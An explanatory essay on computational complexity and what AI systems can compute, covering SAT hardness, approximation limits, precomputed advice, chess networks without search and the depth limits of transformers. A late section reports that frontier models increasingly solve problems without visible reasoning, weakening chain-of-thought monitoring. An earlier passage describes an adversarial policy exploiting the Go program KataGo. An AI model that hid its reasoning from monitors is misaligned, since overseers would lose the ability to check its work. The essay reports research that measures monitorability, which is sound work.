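Mathematicians also use SAT solvers. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to check whether the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can be colored red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same color. There are more than 10^2,355 colorings. The solver took about two days on 800 processor cores to show that none of them works.

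The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. A pigeonhole formula with 50 holes has only 2,550 variables, yet solvers that rely on resolution cannot solve it in practice. Theorists can only partly explain why industrial formulas are so much easier. For a particular task, running a good solver on real inputs of increasing size and measuring how quickly the time grows is often more informative. The result applies only to inputs from the same source, but the task may involve no others.

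Random formulas show how much the source matters. Suppose we write down m random conditions on n variables, with three different variables in each. Any given choice of values satisfies a random condition with probability 7/8, so the average number of solutions is

2ⁿ × (7/8)^m.

Formulas with 100 variables and 300 conditions have about 5 trillion solutions on average. With 600 conditions, the average is about 0.00002, so at most one formula in about 50,000 has a solution.

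For large n, formulas go from nearly always solvable to almost never solvable at about 4.27 conditions per variable. At that ratio, formulas with 100 variables still have about 220,000 solutions on average, because a few have enormous numbers of solutions, although many have none. Formulas near this ratio are also the hardest for most solvers. With fewer conditions, a solver soon finds one of the many solutions, and with more, it can abandon each line of search earlier because it reaches a contradiction sooner.

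The difficulty of random formulas near 4.27 conditions per variable depends on whether the task is to find a solution or to prove that none exists. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a method from statistical physics that finds solutions to random formulas with a million variables at about 4.2 conditions per variable. Proving that a random formula has no solution is much harder. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that at any fixed ratio above the threshold, nearly all formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs. At a higher fixed ratio the exponent is smaller, but the proofs are still exponentially long.

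### Hidden parameters

Input length doesn't always determine how hard an instance is. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 measurements, and 1,000 pairs of them contradict each other. We want to remove all the contradictions by discarding at most 20 measurements. There are about 4 × 10⁵⁵ sets of 20 to try.

Instead, we can pick any contradictory pair. We must discard at least one of its two measurements, so we try discarding the first and then, separately, the second. In each case, we pick another contradictory pair from the remaining measurements and do the same. We stop after 20 discards, so there are at most 2²⁰ branches, or about a million. If each branch takes about 1,000 steps, the whole search takes about a billion steps, or about a second.

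This problem, called *vertex cover*, is NP-complete. The running time is about 2ᵏ × n, where n is the number of contradictory pairs and k is the number of measurements we may discard. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the running time, and so does allowing one more discard. With k = 60 and the same 1,000 pairs, the search could take about 37,000 years.

Theorists call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a fixed power of n, where f may grow very quickly but doesn't depend on n. Trying every group of k friends on Facebook takes about nᵏ steps, which doesn't fit this definition because the power of n grows with k.

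The parameter can also describe the shape of the input. Suppose we want to color a map with three colors, and its million countries form a strip five countries wide and 200,000 long. We can work from one end to the other, keeping track only of which colorings of the last five countries fit with some valid coloring of the countries before them. There are at most 3⁵ = 243 of those. Adding the next country means trying three colors with each, or at most 729 combinations. The whole map therefore takes at most 729 million steps, which a computer can do in less than a second.

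*Treewidth* extends the idea of width to networks that branch. A network has treewidth at most k if we can arrange overlapping groups of at most k + 1 nodes in a tree so that

- every node is in some group
- any two linked nodes are together in at least one group
- the groups that contain any one node are connected to each other in the tree.

A network without loops has treewidth 1 if it has any links, and the strip has treewidth 5. Given such an arrangement, three-coloring a map of n countries with treewidth k takes about 3^(k+1) × n steps. If the same million countries instead form a square grid, 1,000 on each side, the treewidth is 1,000 and the formula gives 3^1001 steps per country, which is far too many for the method to be useful.

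Some practical inputs have small treewidth because of how people make them. Mikkel Thorup showed in 1998 that the flow diagram of any C program without "goto" statements has treewidth at most 6. Programmers build such code from nested blocks, which keeps the treewidth small.

### Worst cases that noise destroys

The *simplex method*, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, solves linear programs by moving along the edges of the set of possible plans, from one corner to a better one. In practice it usually needs few moves. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a distorted cube on which Dantzig's rule for choosing the next corner visits every corner, about 10¹⁵ of them with 50 variables and 100 constraints.

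Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in 2001 with *smoothed analysis*. An opponent chooses the worst input x, and then we add a little random noise to every number in it. If t is the running time, the smoothed running time is

the largest average of t(x + noise) among all inputs x of a given size.

With no noise, the smoothed running time is the worst-case running time. With so much noise that x no longer matters, it is an average over random inputs. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, it is polynomial in the input size and in 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the noise. The long path around the cube depends on exact slopes, so small random changes open up shortcuts.

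This result is useful when the numbers are measured, since prices, distances and demands already contain errors that nobody chose. It is less useful when the input consists of exact yes-or-no facts, or when someone can choose every number down to its last decimal place.

### Hard on average

To break a code or predict a random system, we may need to solve typical instances rather than contrived ones. A problem is hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of the inputs generated in a stated way. NP-completeness doesn't imply hardness on average, because the hard instances could be extremely rare.

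For the permanent, however, typical matrices are about as hard as the worst ones. Richard Lipton pointed this out in 1991, using an idea of Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum. Suppose a program computes most permanents correctly but fails on the matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). We choose a random matrix R, say with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), and ask the program for the permanents of M + R, M + 2R and M + 3R. The answers are 20, 32 and 46. The permanent of M + tR is a polynomial in t of degree 2, so three values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is

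3 × 20 − 3 × 32 + 46 = 10,

which is the permanent of M.

To make "random matrix" precise, we keep only each number's remainder after division by a large prime. Each matrix we ask about, taken on its own, is then completely random, whatever M is. A 20-by-20 matrix takes 21 questions. If the program is wrong on 1% of matrices, all 21 answers are right at least 79% of the time, and we can repeat the procedure and take the most common result. We can therefore turn a program that works on 99% of matrices into one that works on all of them.

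There is no known argument like this for 3-SAT. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, depending on how worst-case and average-case hardness are related:

| World | What is true there |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good |
| Heuristica | Problems in NP can be hard in the worst case but are easy on average |
| Pessiland | We can generate hard instances, but not together with their solutions |
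| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, but public-key cryptography is impossible |
| Cryptomania | Two strangers can exchange secrets over an open channel |

Fortnow reports that most theorists, though not all, think we live in Cryptomania. A proof that P ≠ NP would still leave four of the five worlds possible, including Heuristica, where a superintelligent system could solve nearly every instance it came across. Even in Cryptomania, only certain ways of generating inputs are guaranteed to produce hard ones. Fortnow suggests we may be heading for a practical "Optiland", in which software handles most of the optimisation problems people care about while encryption remains secure.

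### How good a fast approximation can be

Allowing a slightly worse answer can make a problem much easier. Fortnow describes a tour of 28.9 million parsecs through more than two million stars that is at most 683 parsecs longer than the shortest possible tour. An error of at most 0.0024% matters only to someone who needs the exact optimum.

An *approximation ratio* is a guarantee that covers every instance of a problem, not just one. An algorithm has ratio 0.9 for a maximisation problem if it always achieves at least 90% of the best possible value. The best ratio that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve varies greatly between NP-hard problems. Sanjeev Arora showed in 1996 that, for any fixed percentage, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a tour of points in the plane whose length is within that percentage of the shortest.

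3-SAT has a definite limit. If we choose values at random, each condition with three different variables holds with probability 7/8, so on average we satisfy 7/8 of them. (Any formula with fewer than eight such conditions therefore has a solution, because on average less than one condition fails.) Johan Håstad proved around the turn of the century that doing better is NP-hard. For any ratio above 7/8, such as 0.89, he gave a translation of the following kind:

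- If a formula has a solution, so does its translation.
- If it has none, no choice of values satisfies more than, say, 88% of the conditions in the translation.

An algorithm with ratio 0.89 would satisfy at least 89% of the conditions in the first case and couldn't do so in the second. We could therefore use it to determine whether the original formula has a solution. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than random guessing does.

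For *Max-Cut*, guessing is not the best we can do. The problem is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A random division cuts half the links on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm that guarantees about 0.878 of the optimum:

1. Place the nodes on a sphere, which may have as many dimensions as there are nodes. A link whose ends are at an angle θ (theta) scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 for opposite points and 0 for identical ones. Find the placement with the highest total score.
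2. Slice the sphere in half through its center in a random direction. The two halves are the two groups.

Step 1 is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it quickly to any desired accuracy. The solution's total score is at least the size of the best cut, because we could place the best cut's two groups at opposite poles. In step 2, the slice separates the ends of a link with probability θ/180°. This probability is at least 0.878 times the link's score at every angle. The ratio is lowest at about 134°, where the probability is 0.742 and the score is 0.845.

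The best cut of a five-node ring cuts four links, because any cut of a ring with an odd number of links leaves at least one uncut. On the sphere, neighboring nodes end up 144° apart, so each link scores about 0.905 and the total is about 4.52. The slice cuts each link with probability 0.8, so it cuts four on average.

For three decades nobody knew whether a better guarantee was possible. *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* (August 2026) explains that theorists had proved NP-hardness only for ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941. For ratios between 0.878 and 0.941, the evidence for hardness depended on a conjecture.

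### The Unique Games theorem

Subhash Khot proposed the *Unique Games Conjecture* in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of R values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Suppose x, y and z can each be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and we count in a circle, so that 4 + 1 = 0. The constraints might be

y = x + 1, z = y + 2, z = x + 3.

We can quickly tell whether all the constraints of such a game can be satisfied at once. Setting x to 0 forces y = 1 and z = 3, which also satisfies the third constraint. If a starting value leads to a contradiction, we try another of the R possible values. But if the third constraint is z = x + 4, we can satisfy at most two of the three. In a large network with a few bad constraints like this, using one of them to set a variable can also make the variables we set from it wrong, and we don't know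 which constraints to ignore.

The conjecture is that this is extremely hard to get around. For any two small positive numbers ε and δ, there is a number of values R for which it is NP-hard to distinguish

- games in which we can satisfy at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints
- games in which we can satisfy at most a fraction δ.

With ε = δ = 0.01, for example, it would be NP-hard even to tell a 99% satisfiable game from a 1% satisfiable one.

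By 2018, theorists had proved a version of the conjecture with just under one half in place of 1 − ε (*On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture*, 2018). OpenAI released a proof of the full conjecture on October 6, 2026 (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The accompanying Lean proof covers the full statement (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026). The proof translates 3-SAT formulas into unique games in polynomial time.

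Many theorists had doubted the conjecture, partly because an algorithm from 2010 solves the relevant unique games in less than exponential time. The two results are compatible because translating a formula into a game can make the input much larger. Suppose a formula of length n becomes a game of size N = n²⁰, and the algorithm solves the game in 2^(N^0.1) steps. That is 2^(n²) steps for the original formula, more than it would take to try every choice of values. So if P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness result for an approximation rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, but it may not rule out every algorithm fast enough for inputs of moderate size.

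The theorem matters because many other results depended on it. In 2004 Khot and three colleagues had shown that if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm for Max-Cut beats Goemans and Williamson's ratio unless P = NP. Prasad Raghavendra extended this in 2008 to every constraint satisfaction problem where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. One general method, a convex relaxation followed by rounding, gets as close as we like to the best ratio that any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve. Bulatov and Zhuk's theorem is the counterpart for exact answers.

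According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI also released proofs that don't go through unique games for some of these problems. One covers Max-Cut and another covers vertex cover, the problem of the contradictory measurements. A simple method for vertex cover is to pick a contradictory pair, discard both measurements, and repeat until no contradictions remain. The pairs we pick don't overlap, and any solution has to discard at least one measurement from each, so we never discard more than twice the minimum. It is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed factor below two, such as 1.99.

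Knowing which method is best doesn't always tell us how good it is. *MAX SAT* asks us to satisfy as many conditions as possible when the conditions can have any number of items. Single-item conditions are harder to satisfy because a random choice satisfies them only half the time. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that mixing lengths lowers the limit below the 7/8 for 3-SAT. With up to nine items per condition, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 0.8734 unless P = NP. The best guarantee proved for a specific algorithm is 0.7968, so the exact limit is still unknown.

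All these ratios describe the worst network or formula. A more careful analysis in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that if 99% of a network's links can run between two groups, Goemans and Williamson's algorithm cuts about 93.6% of all the links on average. A superintelligent system can't guarantee 0.88 of the best cut for every network in polynomial time unless P = NP, but it could still do much better than that on every network anyone gives it.

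### Tasks that are harder than the textbook problem

A real task can also be harder than the problem it resembles. Matching people with jobs is in P. If each person also needs a room, and only certain combinations of person, job and room work, the task becomes three-dimensional matching, which is on Karp's 1972 list of NP-complete problems.

An algorithm that is fast on typical inputs can still be slow if an adversary picks the input. Quicksort, a common sorting method, chooses one item, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each part in the same way. A million items in random order take about 25 million comparisons. If the program always chooses the first item, a list that is already sorted takes about 500 billion, because every split leaves one part empty. An attacker who knows the rule can slow down a server by sending it such lists. Choosing the item at random solves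 this, since the attacker can no longer tell in advance which lists will be slow.

The same weakness can affect programs that are far better than people on ordinary inputs. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet it was weak enough for amateurs to beat. KataGo's strength in normal play was a poor guide to how well it would play in positions that an opponent had sought out because KataGo handled them badly.

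Some adversaries respond to each move. Finding the shortest route on a map is easy, but it gets harder if some roads may be closed and the driver discovers this only on reaching them. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed around 1990 that finding a strategy with a good guarantee, whichever roads turn out to be closed, is *PSPACE-complete*, which means as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The driver needs a first move that works for every closure, then a second move that works for every closure after that, and so on. Fortnow points out that perfect play in games like chess has the same form, and that even a proof of P = NP wouldn't necessarily provide a way to play perfectly.

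## Counting search that was done in advance

A system that answers a hard question at once may have an algorithm that avoids search, or it may be using the results of an earlier search. Someone may have worked out the answers and stored them in a table, or training may have adjusted a network until its answers were good. For example, a network that predicts protein structures learns from structures that laboratories spent decades determining. Similarly, a newborn foal can stand within a few hours because natural selection has already favored the reflexes that work.

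Euclid's algorithm works on numbers of any length without further preparation, but a table of answers for inputs of one size usually doesn't help with the next size up. The computation needed to prepare each new table may grow exponentially with input size.

### A table for every fixed size

Every yes-or-no problem has a table of answers for any fixed input size, because there are only finitely many inputs. With four variables, there are 32 possible 3-SAT conditions that use three different variables. A formula can include or omit each condition, so there are 2³² formulas, or about 4.3 billion. At one bit per answer, the table takes up about half a gigabyte.

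With five variables there are 80 possible conditions and 2⁸⁰ formulas, so the table would take about 150 billion terabytes. Yet trying all 32 choices of values on one formula takes at most 2,560 checks. A table is worth building only if the inputs are few and we expect to look up many of them.

Chess endgames meet both conditions. An endgame table lists every position with a few pieces, including the kings, and gives the result if both sides play perfectly. Programmers build it by working backwards:

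1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player whose turn it is.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A program with the finished table plays these endgames perfectly and almost instantly. One position with seven pieces takes 549 moves to win, and a lookup still finds the right first move at once.

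| Pieces on the board | Positions | Size of the widely used Syzygy tables |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | about 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | about 150 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | about 18 terabytes |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | no complete set |

Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly a hundred. The computer scientist John Tromp estimates that the full game, which starts with 32 pieces, has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Even at one silicon atom per result, the table would weigh about 22 million billion tonnes. A perfect table for 8-by-8 chess therefore exists mathematically, but nobody can build it by listing positions.

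### Advice that serves every input of one size

Stored information can be much more compact than a table. Theorists call it *advice*, meaning a string that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. A problem is in the class *P/poly* if there are a polynomial-time algorithm M and, for every n, an advice string aₙ of polynomial length such that

M(x, aₙ) gives the right answer for every input x of length n.

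These are exactly the problems that polynomial-size Boolean circuits can solve. Given such circuits, we can use the description of the n-th one as advice. Conversely, we can lay out M's steps on inputs of length n as a circuit and wire the advice into it.

Testing whether a number is prime shows how well advice can work. The Miller–Rabin test checks a number using a second, randomly chosen number, called a base. A prime passes with every base, and a composite number passes with at most a quarter of them. If we choose n bases at random, a given composite number passes with all of them with probability at most 1/4ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ composite numbers with n binary digits, so the average number that pass with all n bases is less than 2ⁿ/4ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ. Since this average is below one, there is at least one list of n bases with which every one of these composite numbers fails at least once.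 We can store that list and use it instead of random bases.

Leonard Adleman showed in 1978 that this argument works for every problem that a randomised algorithm solves in polynomial time. In practice the list can be very short. The twelve primes from 2 to 37 are enough for every number below 3 × 10²³.

The definition of P/poly puts no limit on the work of finding the advice. Suppose the input is a row of n ones and the question is whether the n-th computer program ever halts. One bit of advice for each input length is enough to answer it, but Turing's proof implies that no algorithm can produce all of those bits. P/poly therefore contains problems that no algorithm solves at every size. When we ask what a real system could do, we have to include the work of finding the advice.

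### The Karp–Lipton theorem

In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton gave a reason to doubt that polynomial advice could also solve NP-complete problems. Their theorem involves questions that seem somewhat harder than those in NP. A question in NP is whether some y passes a test. A railway planner might instead ask whether, for every set x of cancelled trains, there is a timetable y that still works. The *polynomial hierarchy* contains all questions like this that alternate between "for every" and "there is" some fixed number of times.

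Suppose small circuits for 3-SAT exist. For any particular set of cancellations, finding a timetable is a problem in NP, so we can translate it into 3-SAT. A circuit C that decides 3-SAT can then find a timetable one variable at a time. The railway's question therefore has the same answer as this one:

Is there a small circuit C such that, for every x, the timetable found with C works?

We test each timetable the circuit leads to, so we don't have to trust the circuit. The argument turns "for every x there is a y" into "there is a C such that for every x". Repeating the swap shortens any longer chain of alternations to two. Theorists call this a *collapse* of the hierarchy to its second level, and most think it is very unlikely, because each extra alternation seems to allow harder questions.

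This is why they don't expect small tables, or any other polynomial amount of advice, to solve NP-complete problems at every size. It is evidence rather than proof, since nobody has shown that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't by itself rule out small circuits.

The theorem also implies nothing about any particular input size. We can think of a trained network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as advice. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, about a ninth the size of the seven-piece endgame tables. That may be plenty for the inputs that come up in practice. But the amount of advice stays the same as the inputs grow, so a single network with fixed parameters is an ordinary algorithm with a lot of data built in.

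### Playing chess without searching

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search they could move into a neural network through training. They took the positions from 10 million games played on Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in each position. Stockfish searched through possible continuations for up to 50 milliseconds per move. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years.

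The team then trained networks to predict Stockfish's estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. It never examines the opponent's possible replies one by one.

The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network can't have relied on remembering them.

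It was still much weaker than the engine it had learned from. The ratings in the table come from a tournament between the programs, so they aren't comparable with the rating against people. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program whose network learned by playing against itself.

| Program | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
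| Network with 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2935 | 100% |

The largest network is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, so by the usual rating formula it would be expected to score about 9% against it. Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that the network's occasional tactical mistakes do it more harm against programs.

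The network also had trouble finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so it sometimes drifted between winning plans without completing any of them. To fix this, the team let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, so the program did use search in those positions.

Other networks soon played better without search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that a design from the Leela project beat networks similar in size to theirs while using less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes that design and gives an example of it finding the only move that reaches a *fortress*, a position the weaker side can hold indefinitely. Fortresses are awkward for search because looking a few moves further ahead doesn't show that the defense will last.

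### Future moves inside the network

A network that doesn't search through moves one by one may still do something like it internally. Jenner and colleagues looked for this in Leela's network, with its search switched off, on puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports three findings:

- The network keeps a set of numbers for each square. Changing those on the square where the player's next move but one should land, two turns ahead, had an unusually large effect on the move it chose now.
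- Some parts of the network pass information between the squares involved in successive moves, including from a later move back to an earlier one.
- A simple program that reads the network's internal numbers could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The result for the simple program shows only that the network contains the information. The changes to individual squares are stronger evidence because they show that the network uses it.

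Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. The look-ahead doesn't always determine the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles whose solution appears partway through the network's computation but not in its final choice, and attributes this to learned preferences overriding the look-ahead.

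"Chess without search" is therefore slightly misleading. Training moved most of the search to an earlier time, but the resulting network still looks ahead a limited amount for each move. The number of layers sets this limit. Ruoss and colleagues tested a small network with its parameters spread over different numbers of layers. It solved 54.7% of the puzzles with two layers and 81.3% with 16, but 32 layers brought no further improvement.

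### What one pass through a transformer can compute

These chess networks are *transformers*, the design that most language models also use. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, such as short pieces of text, and updates all of them in parallel, layer by layer. A longer input requires more computation in each layer, but the number of layers stays the same, so one run through them, called a *pass*, always takes the same number of consecutive steps.

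This makes a single pass similar to a circuit of fixed depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) defines the class *TC⁰* as the problems that such circuits can solve with polynomially many "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that these circuits can reproduce anything a transformer does in one pass, provided the transformer's numbers aren't too precise.

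TC⁰ circuits can add, multiply and sort numbers, but they appear unable to do some things that any ordinary program does easily. Suppose a clock hand has 60 possible positions and we want to know where it ends up after n turns. The order of the turns doesn't matter, so we can add them all up at once. A 20-sided die also has 60 possible orientations, but its final orientation after n rotations about various axes depends on their order. The obvious method is to track the die's orientation through the rotations one after another.

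A program does this in n steps. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that every problem in *NC¹*, a class of circuits whose depth grows like log n, translates into this kind of rotation problem. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹, which would contradict a conjecture that *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls widely believed. The conjecture was far from proved, and *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) reports that the best lower bounds for TC⁰ circuits were only slightly more than linear in the input size.

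He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on the rotation problem. Even though the training data gave the correct orientation after every rotation, networks that had to answer in one pass could follow only a limited number of them:

| Layers | Rotations followed correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

This limit has little to do with NP-hardness, since the rotation problem is in P. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is also in P, and *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes it as another problem that a single pass is unlikely to solve.

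### Writing out intermediate steps

A language model can get around the limit by writing out its steps in a *chain of thought*. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so writing T tokens gives it T passes in a row. In the rotation problem, the model can write the current orientation after each rotation, so each new line needs only one small calculation.

In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers solved the problem perfectly this way for lists of up to 128 rotations. When the team replaced the written orientations with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing one of 60 orientations. Networks that wrote down only some of the orientations also did no better than guessing.

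A transformer can compute much more if it writes out enough intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a polynomial number of steps is enough to compute anything in P/poly, if we can use a different network for each input size. The network can evaluate a circuit gate by gate, writing down each result. But a single network that writes a polynomial number of steps takes only polynomial time, so unless P = NP, it can't solve every 3-SAT formula. To solve them all, it may have to write exponentially many tokens.

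However, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer that writes only about log n steps stays within TC⁰, while one whose number of layers grows like log n can decide whether two points in a graph are connected. Making the layers wider hardly helps, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial.

### Hard problems without visible reasoning

Language models have nevertheless become better at answering without written steps. In December 2026, UK AISI, which tests models for the British government before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. This matters for safety because people monitor AI systems partly by reading what they write as they work. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues'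 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), finds that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

An OpenAI study from November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), suggests a cause. It found that models reason better without written steps if their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's design help too.

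One such change was central to a dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model reportedly runs some of its layers several times in each pass, which adds depth without adding text. An article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, most of the improvement must come from better use of similar depth. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka suggests in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) that Astra writes less mainly because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

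All of this is consistent with the circuit results, which show that a single pass must fail once the input is long enough but don't establish how long that is. Because a set of test questions has a fixed size, better training can reduce the number of written steps the questions need by fitting more steps into the available layers, finding shortcuts, or storing more facts and partial results.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the trend by how long people take on tasks that models can do. Without written reasoning, the length of these tasks took about twice as long to double as the 182 days that an earlier study found for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. It notes that some of its questions test factual recall, so the measurements don't reflect reasoning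 alone.

Even meaningless text can help a model. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics questions immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler such as a row of numbers. He and colleagues explain that filler lets the model do more work in parallel, but not more consecutive steps.

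### Testing with larger instances

To test whether a system relies on earlier search, we can give it instances larger than any in its training data and measure its time and errors. The time has to include everything the system does after receiving the question, such as written reasoning and any programs it runs.

| As the instances grow | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| time rises slowly and errors stay rare | an algorithm that avoids search |
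| time rises exponentially and errors stay rare | search after the question arrives |
| time hardly rises but errors become common | stored results, or a fixed amount of computation |

The instances also have to stay hard as they grow. With 3-SAT, for example, we could keep random formulas at about 4.27 conditions per variable as we add variables. If we kept the number of conditions fixed instead, the formulas would get easier, and a system that depended on stored results might still pass.

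A system may make more errors on longer problems even if it has the right algorithm, because it occasionally gets a step wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. We can check for this by comparing its measured accuracy with the accuracy we'd expect if the error rate per step were constant.

Results from He and colleagues for the language model Qwen3-32B allow such a check. Using written reasoning, the model solved 62% of rotation problems with four rotations. If its error rate per rotation had stayed constant, it would have solved about 38% of problems with eight rotations and 24% of those with twelve. It actually solved 29% and at most 7.5%, respectively, so a constant error rate doesn't explain the decline.

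We can't run the same test on ordinary chess, because the board has a fixed size and Ruoss and colleagues' network can't accept a 9-by-9 position as input. The theorem on n-by-n chess implies that any polynomial-time network that accepted boards of every size would misjudge some positions. On the ordinary board, we can instead use puzzles with longer and longer solutions and see at what length a network that answers in one pass begins to fail.

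## Weighing hardness that is only conjectured

Most practical claims of hardness rest on a conjecture rather than a theorem. The evidence is usually that people have looked for a fast algorithm for decades without success, and that reductions tie the problem to others on which people have also failed. In October and November 2026, AI systems refuted some of the best-known hardness conjectures and proved others, so we can now check how reliable that evidence was.

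### The evidence beforehand

Bill Gasarch writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow. His post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains notes from about two years earlier on why he believed four conjectures. He believed the first, P ≠ NP, because many people had failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and because such an algorithm would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. He found the second reason more compelling.

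The other three conjectures were about 3-SAT, adding up numbers (3SUM) and shortest routes (APSP). People had failed on these problems too, but Gasarch regretted that no result like Cook's theorem supported these conjectures. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, and the same was true of APSP. He believed all three conjectures anyway, but by the time he published the notes, all three had turned out to be false.

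Reductions between problems are useful evidence of hardness if different people have attacked the problems in different ways. If twenty groups have each failed to solve a different one of twenty equivalent problems, it is as if they had all failed on the same problem. But if every group relied on the same few techniques, the twenty failures are little more evidence than one, and a single new technique can solve all twenty problems.

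Theorists also argued that a problem is hard by showing that a fast algorithm for it would have consequences that would surprise them. In the *orthogonal vectors* problem, we are given n strings of 0s and 1s and want to know whether two of them never have a 1 in the same position. Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) showed that a substantially faster algorithm for this problem would give surprisingly fast algorithms for two others, for which nobody had come close to improving even slightly on exhaustive search. This kind of argument is persuasive only to someone who is already confident that the other two problems are hard.

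### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Trying every choice of values for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, but faster algorithms for 3-SAT have existed for decades. The consultant John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes one from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. Kovacs-Deak (2021), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, lists later ones that take about 1.3303ⁿ steps, or 1.308ⁿ if the algorithm may make random choices. For 100 variables, the randomized algorithm takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps instead of about 10³⁰.

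All of these running times are still exponential, but with a smaller and smaller base. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that the base can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Their *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) is that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, because an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute ETH but wouldn't be polynomial.

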